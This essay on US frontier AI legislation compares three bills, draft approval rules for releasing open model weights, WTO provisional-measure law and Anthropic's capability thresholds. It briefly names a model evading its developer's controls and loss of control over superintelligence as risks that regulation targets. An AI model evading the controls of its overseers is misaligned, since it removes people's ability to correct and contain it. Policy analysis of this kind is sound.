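| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | New bill, 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Evidence required | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standard | Enough to win approval | That the model meets government safety standards |
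| Power to block | Government can stop a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can stop an unacceptably dangerous model |

Classified by who must prove what, FRONTIER is a review with a power to block and MONITOR is a licence. SAFE AI is closer to a licence because the developer has to meet a standard, but how close depends largely on what the standard requires.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary would license the independent organisations that evaluate developers, rather than the models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation supported the July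 version, which would have let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment. That version would also have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, which the revised bill would not do. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not signed on to the revision.

Supporters of SAFE AI object to letting companies set their own standards. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican backing any of the three current bills, said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release. In the September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for much the same things: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and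 freedom for states to go further.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, gave the main argument for FRONTIER's approach in a statement on Capitol Releases. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of independent evaluators who answer for the results. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that this market does not exist yet, and concludes that the government should do the testing first and hand it over later, if at all. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

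The case for government testing seems even stronger for biology. The tests involve sensitive information, there are few models to test, and evaluators who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. Freedman's worry about rules becoming fixed is a good reason to let the regulator change the tests without a new law, and a government tester could change them as easily as a private one.

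SAFE AI would also require evaluators to test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills, but criticise its timing. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

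### Appeals, open weights and weaker powers

A company that is refused approval needs a way to appeal. SAFE AI's sponsors promise due process. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill in September under which a company could have challenged a blocked release in federal court. That bill would also have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions. This puts the burden of proof on the developer but makes it easier to meet, because a company can document its precautions even if nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe.

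For open weights, when a regulator can act matters more than how much power it has. MONITOR's approval comes before release, so it could keep dangerous weights private, whereas a later suspension order could not recall them. But blocking publication in advance raises the legal problem discussed earlier. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, though they doubt that weights themselves are protected speech.

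Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government a much narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

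Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic says the bill contains sensible policies it has recommended since June. A high standard protects developers from arbitrary refusals, which is reasonable to want after the events of June. But "imminent" is a poor test for open weights. An attacker might use a published model two years after its release, when nobody could withdraw it, so the danger may never be imminent while the release can still be stopped.

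### Developers who hold back and people who want a halt

Developers can also limit a release themselves. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that defenders could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Executive Order 14409 builds on this practice by inviting developers and the government to choose trusted partners together.

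A company can restrict access to a model without any new law, and can widen access at any time. The partners who get access also provide evidence of what the model can do. But the company decides who gets the advantage of using it, and can't make its competitors do the same. Restricting access also doesn't work for a developer whose whole purpose is to publish weights, unless the developer delays publication and lets outsiders study the model in the meantime.

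The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. Such a ban would not remove any existing products, so people could lose fewer benefits immediately than under the approval rule. It would be harder to apply, though, because developers do much of the same research whether they are working towards superintelligence or better ordinary tools.

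The statement includes conditions for ending the ban, but nobody is responsible for deciding when scientists agree, so a determined minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Supporters can answer that this is the right default when a mistake could be permanent. That answer is stronger for a loss of control over superintelligent AI than for a new open-weight model that is slightly better than the last.

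Claims Journal reported that several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. In a lawsuit, the people who want the halt bear the burden of proof, and a judge may well give little weight to an executive's prediction.

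Some people inside the companies have asked for something milder. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. It did not ask for an immediate halt. Governments could not enforce even a short pause without such tools. A bill that responds to the statement would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

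### Provisional measures in trade law

Food-safety law offers a model for temporary restrictions based on thin evidence. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, countries normally have to base their restrictions on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets them adopt a provisional measure based on the available information where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", but they must look for the missing evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

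The WTO's Appellate Body treats these as separate conditions, and a country that fails any of them loses the exception. In 1999 it ruled against Japan's requirement that exporters test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit, because Japan had neither sought the evidence it needed nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time. In a 2003 case over Japan's restrictions on apples, it held that insufficient evidence is not the same as scientific uncertainty. Evidence is insufficient if there is too little of it for an adequate risk assessment, but experts can still be uncertain when they have plenty.

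This distinction mattered in the 2006 WTO case on the European Union's regulation of genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained about the EU's approval system and about bans in six member states. The WTO panel found that the EU had stopped approving new crops between 1999 and 2003, which caused undue delay. It also rejected the national bans, which the EU had defended under Article 5.7. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops, so the panel concluded there was enough evidence for a risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

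The agreement does not cover AI models, but its conditions would improve the approval rule. The rule would probably meet the first condition today, because no trial has compared novices using open weights with novices using the same model behind safeguards. If a good trial made that comparison and found no difference, a government could no longer justify the restriction by saying that some experts were still worried.

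Article 5.7's duty to review a measure within a "reasonable" period is vague, which matters more for AI than for fruit. The case on modified crops took more than three years from the first complaint to the ruling, and developers would release several generations of AI models in that time. A fixed date is therefore better for the approval rule.

### What Anthropic's thresholds show about triggers

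A government can use a trigger to set its response before anyone knows what the evidence will show. AI companies have tried something similar with if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain step if a model shows a certain ability. Anthropic has one of the longest records with these commitments.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Anthropic's commitment to add safeguards in such cases worked as a precautionary rule should, since the company acted before anyone was hurt and could still sell the model.

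Anthropic had promised to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so the promise became harder to keep as competition grew. A company can also rewrite its own policy. A law would remove both problems, at least within one country, because it would bind the rivals too and the company could not repeal it.

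In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It explained in its securities filing that it based this on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A threshold that counts expected progress can give people time to prepare, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it, and here Anthropic was judging itself. In August, its private estimates of the speed-up had already been less reassuring than its public ones.

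The three episodes suggest that a trigger is more reliable when the response is not too burdensome and somebody other than the developer decides whether the condition has been met. They also show that the wording of May 2025 would be difficult to copy into law. "We cannot rule out danger" was a good reason for Anthropic to add filters, but an approval office that could refuse release for the same reason could refuse almost every capable model, since no trial can rule out danger completely.

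### Terms for the approval rule

The approval rule as first described required a licence and had no deadline or end date. The draft below replaces the licence with a review that can block release. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Entry test | The rule covers a model only if it does substantially better on agreed biology tests, with its safeguards removed, than any open-weight model in circulation |
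| Proof | The office must show in a trial that the weights help novices complete harmless stand-in tasks more often than the internet, existing open models or the hosted version do |
| Time limit | The office has 90 days from receiving the model, after which the developer may publish |
| Reasons | The office publishes its reasons for every decision, leaving out only details that would help an attacker |
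| Appeal | To refuse, the office must go to court within the 90 days, and the court has 60 more days to decide |
| Research | Approved outside researchers can study the model while the restriction lasts |
| End of a refusal | The refusal ends when a comparable model is in circulation |
| End of the rule | The rule expires after 12 months unless the legislature renews it on named findings |

The entry test keeps the office from spending time on models like Beam that add little to what people can already download. It uses written tests because they are quick, and a high score would only start a review.

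The trial needs enough participants to detect a real effect. In 2025, 6.6% of participants without AI finished the core tasks. If a new model doubled that rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect the effect four times out of five, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. If the tasks were easy enough for a quarter of the comparison group to finish, 58 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. But easier tasks are less like a real attack, so biologists and security experts should choose them before anybody knows how the model performs.

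If novices do equally well with the hosted version, the government should look at that version's safeguards instead. The office could recruit participants and prepare the tasks before a model arrives. An eight-week trial would then leave about a month of the 90 days for the remaining work. A court might still find 90 days too long for a restraint on publication, and with the appeal a case could last five months. Comparable open models have recently appeared three to eight months after the leading closed ones, so some refusals would end soon after the court confirmed them.

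If the office missed one dangerous model in five, the rule would remove 16% of the risk instead of 20%. The break-even probability would then fall from 0.5% to 0.125% if the narrower entry test cut the yearly cost from $10 billion to $2 billion, but it would rise to 0.625% if the cost stayed at $10 billion. The government would therefore need to check that the entry test spared most models.

### Renewing the rule or letting it lapse

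The legislature should renew the rule only if it finds that a trial from the past year shows added risk, that the models the office refused are still better than anything in circulation, and that the office has met its deadlines. The office would supply the evidence but should not decide, because its staff and budget depend on the outcome.

An automatic expiry date can also go wrong, because a legislature might be too busy or divided to renew a rule that was working. The earlier ten-year example, with a 75% chance that there is no danger and a 25% chance that the yearly risk is 2%, roughly suggests that keeping a needless rule is the worse mistake on average. Suppose that without an expiry date the legislature had only a 20% chance each year of repealing a needless rule. Over the nine years after the first, the rule would waste about $35 billion if there were no danger, or $26 billion on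 average. Now suppose that with an expiry date there were a 20% chance that a needed rule would lapse. Society would lose $270 billion of net protection if the danger were real and the rule lapsed, or $13.5 billion on average.

On these invented figures, the expiry date is the better choice unless the chance of wrongly losing the rule rises above about 38%. A single 90-day extension, available only while a trial is under way, would lower that chance without letting the rule continue indefinitely.

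Some signs of failure should prompt a review before the 12 months are up. If comparable weights appeared abroad within three months of most refusals, the rule would remove too little of the risk, and the government should work on an international agreement or on screening DNA orders instead. If the office often missed its deadlines, developers would be publishing untested models, and the legislature would have to fund the office or close it. If small developers waited much longer than large ones for the same decision, or if refusals fell mainly on companies in dispute with the government, judges and legislators should suspect the office of protecting large developers from competition or punishing companies for their opinions.

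A year without any refusals would be harder to interpret. It might mean that new models added little risk, or that the trials were too small to detect the added risk. To tell these apart, the office should publish each trial's result and the smallest effect the trial could have detected.
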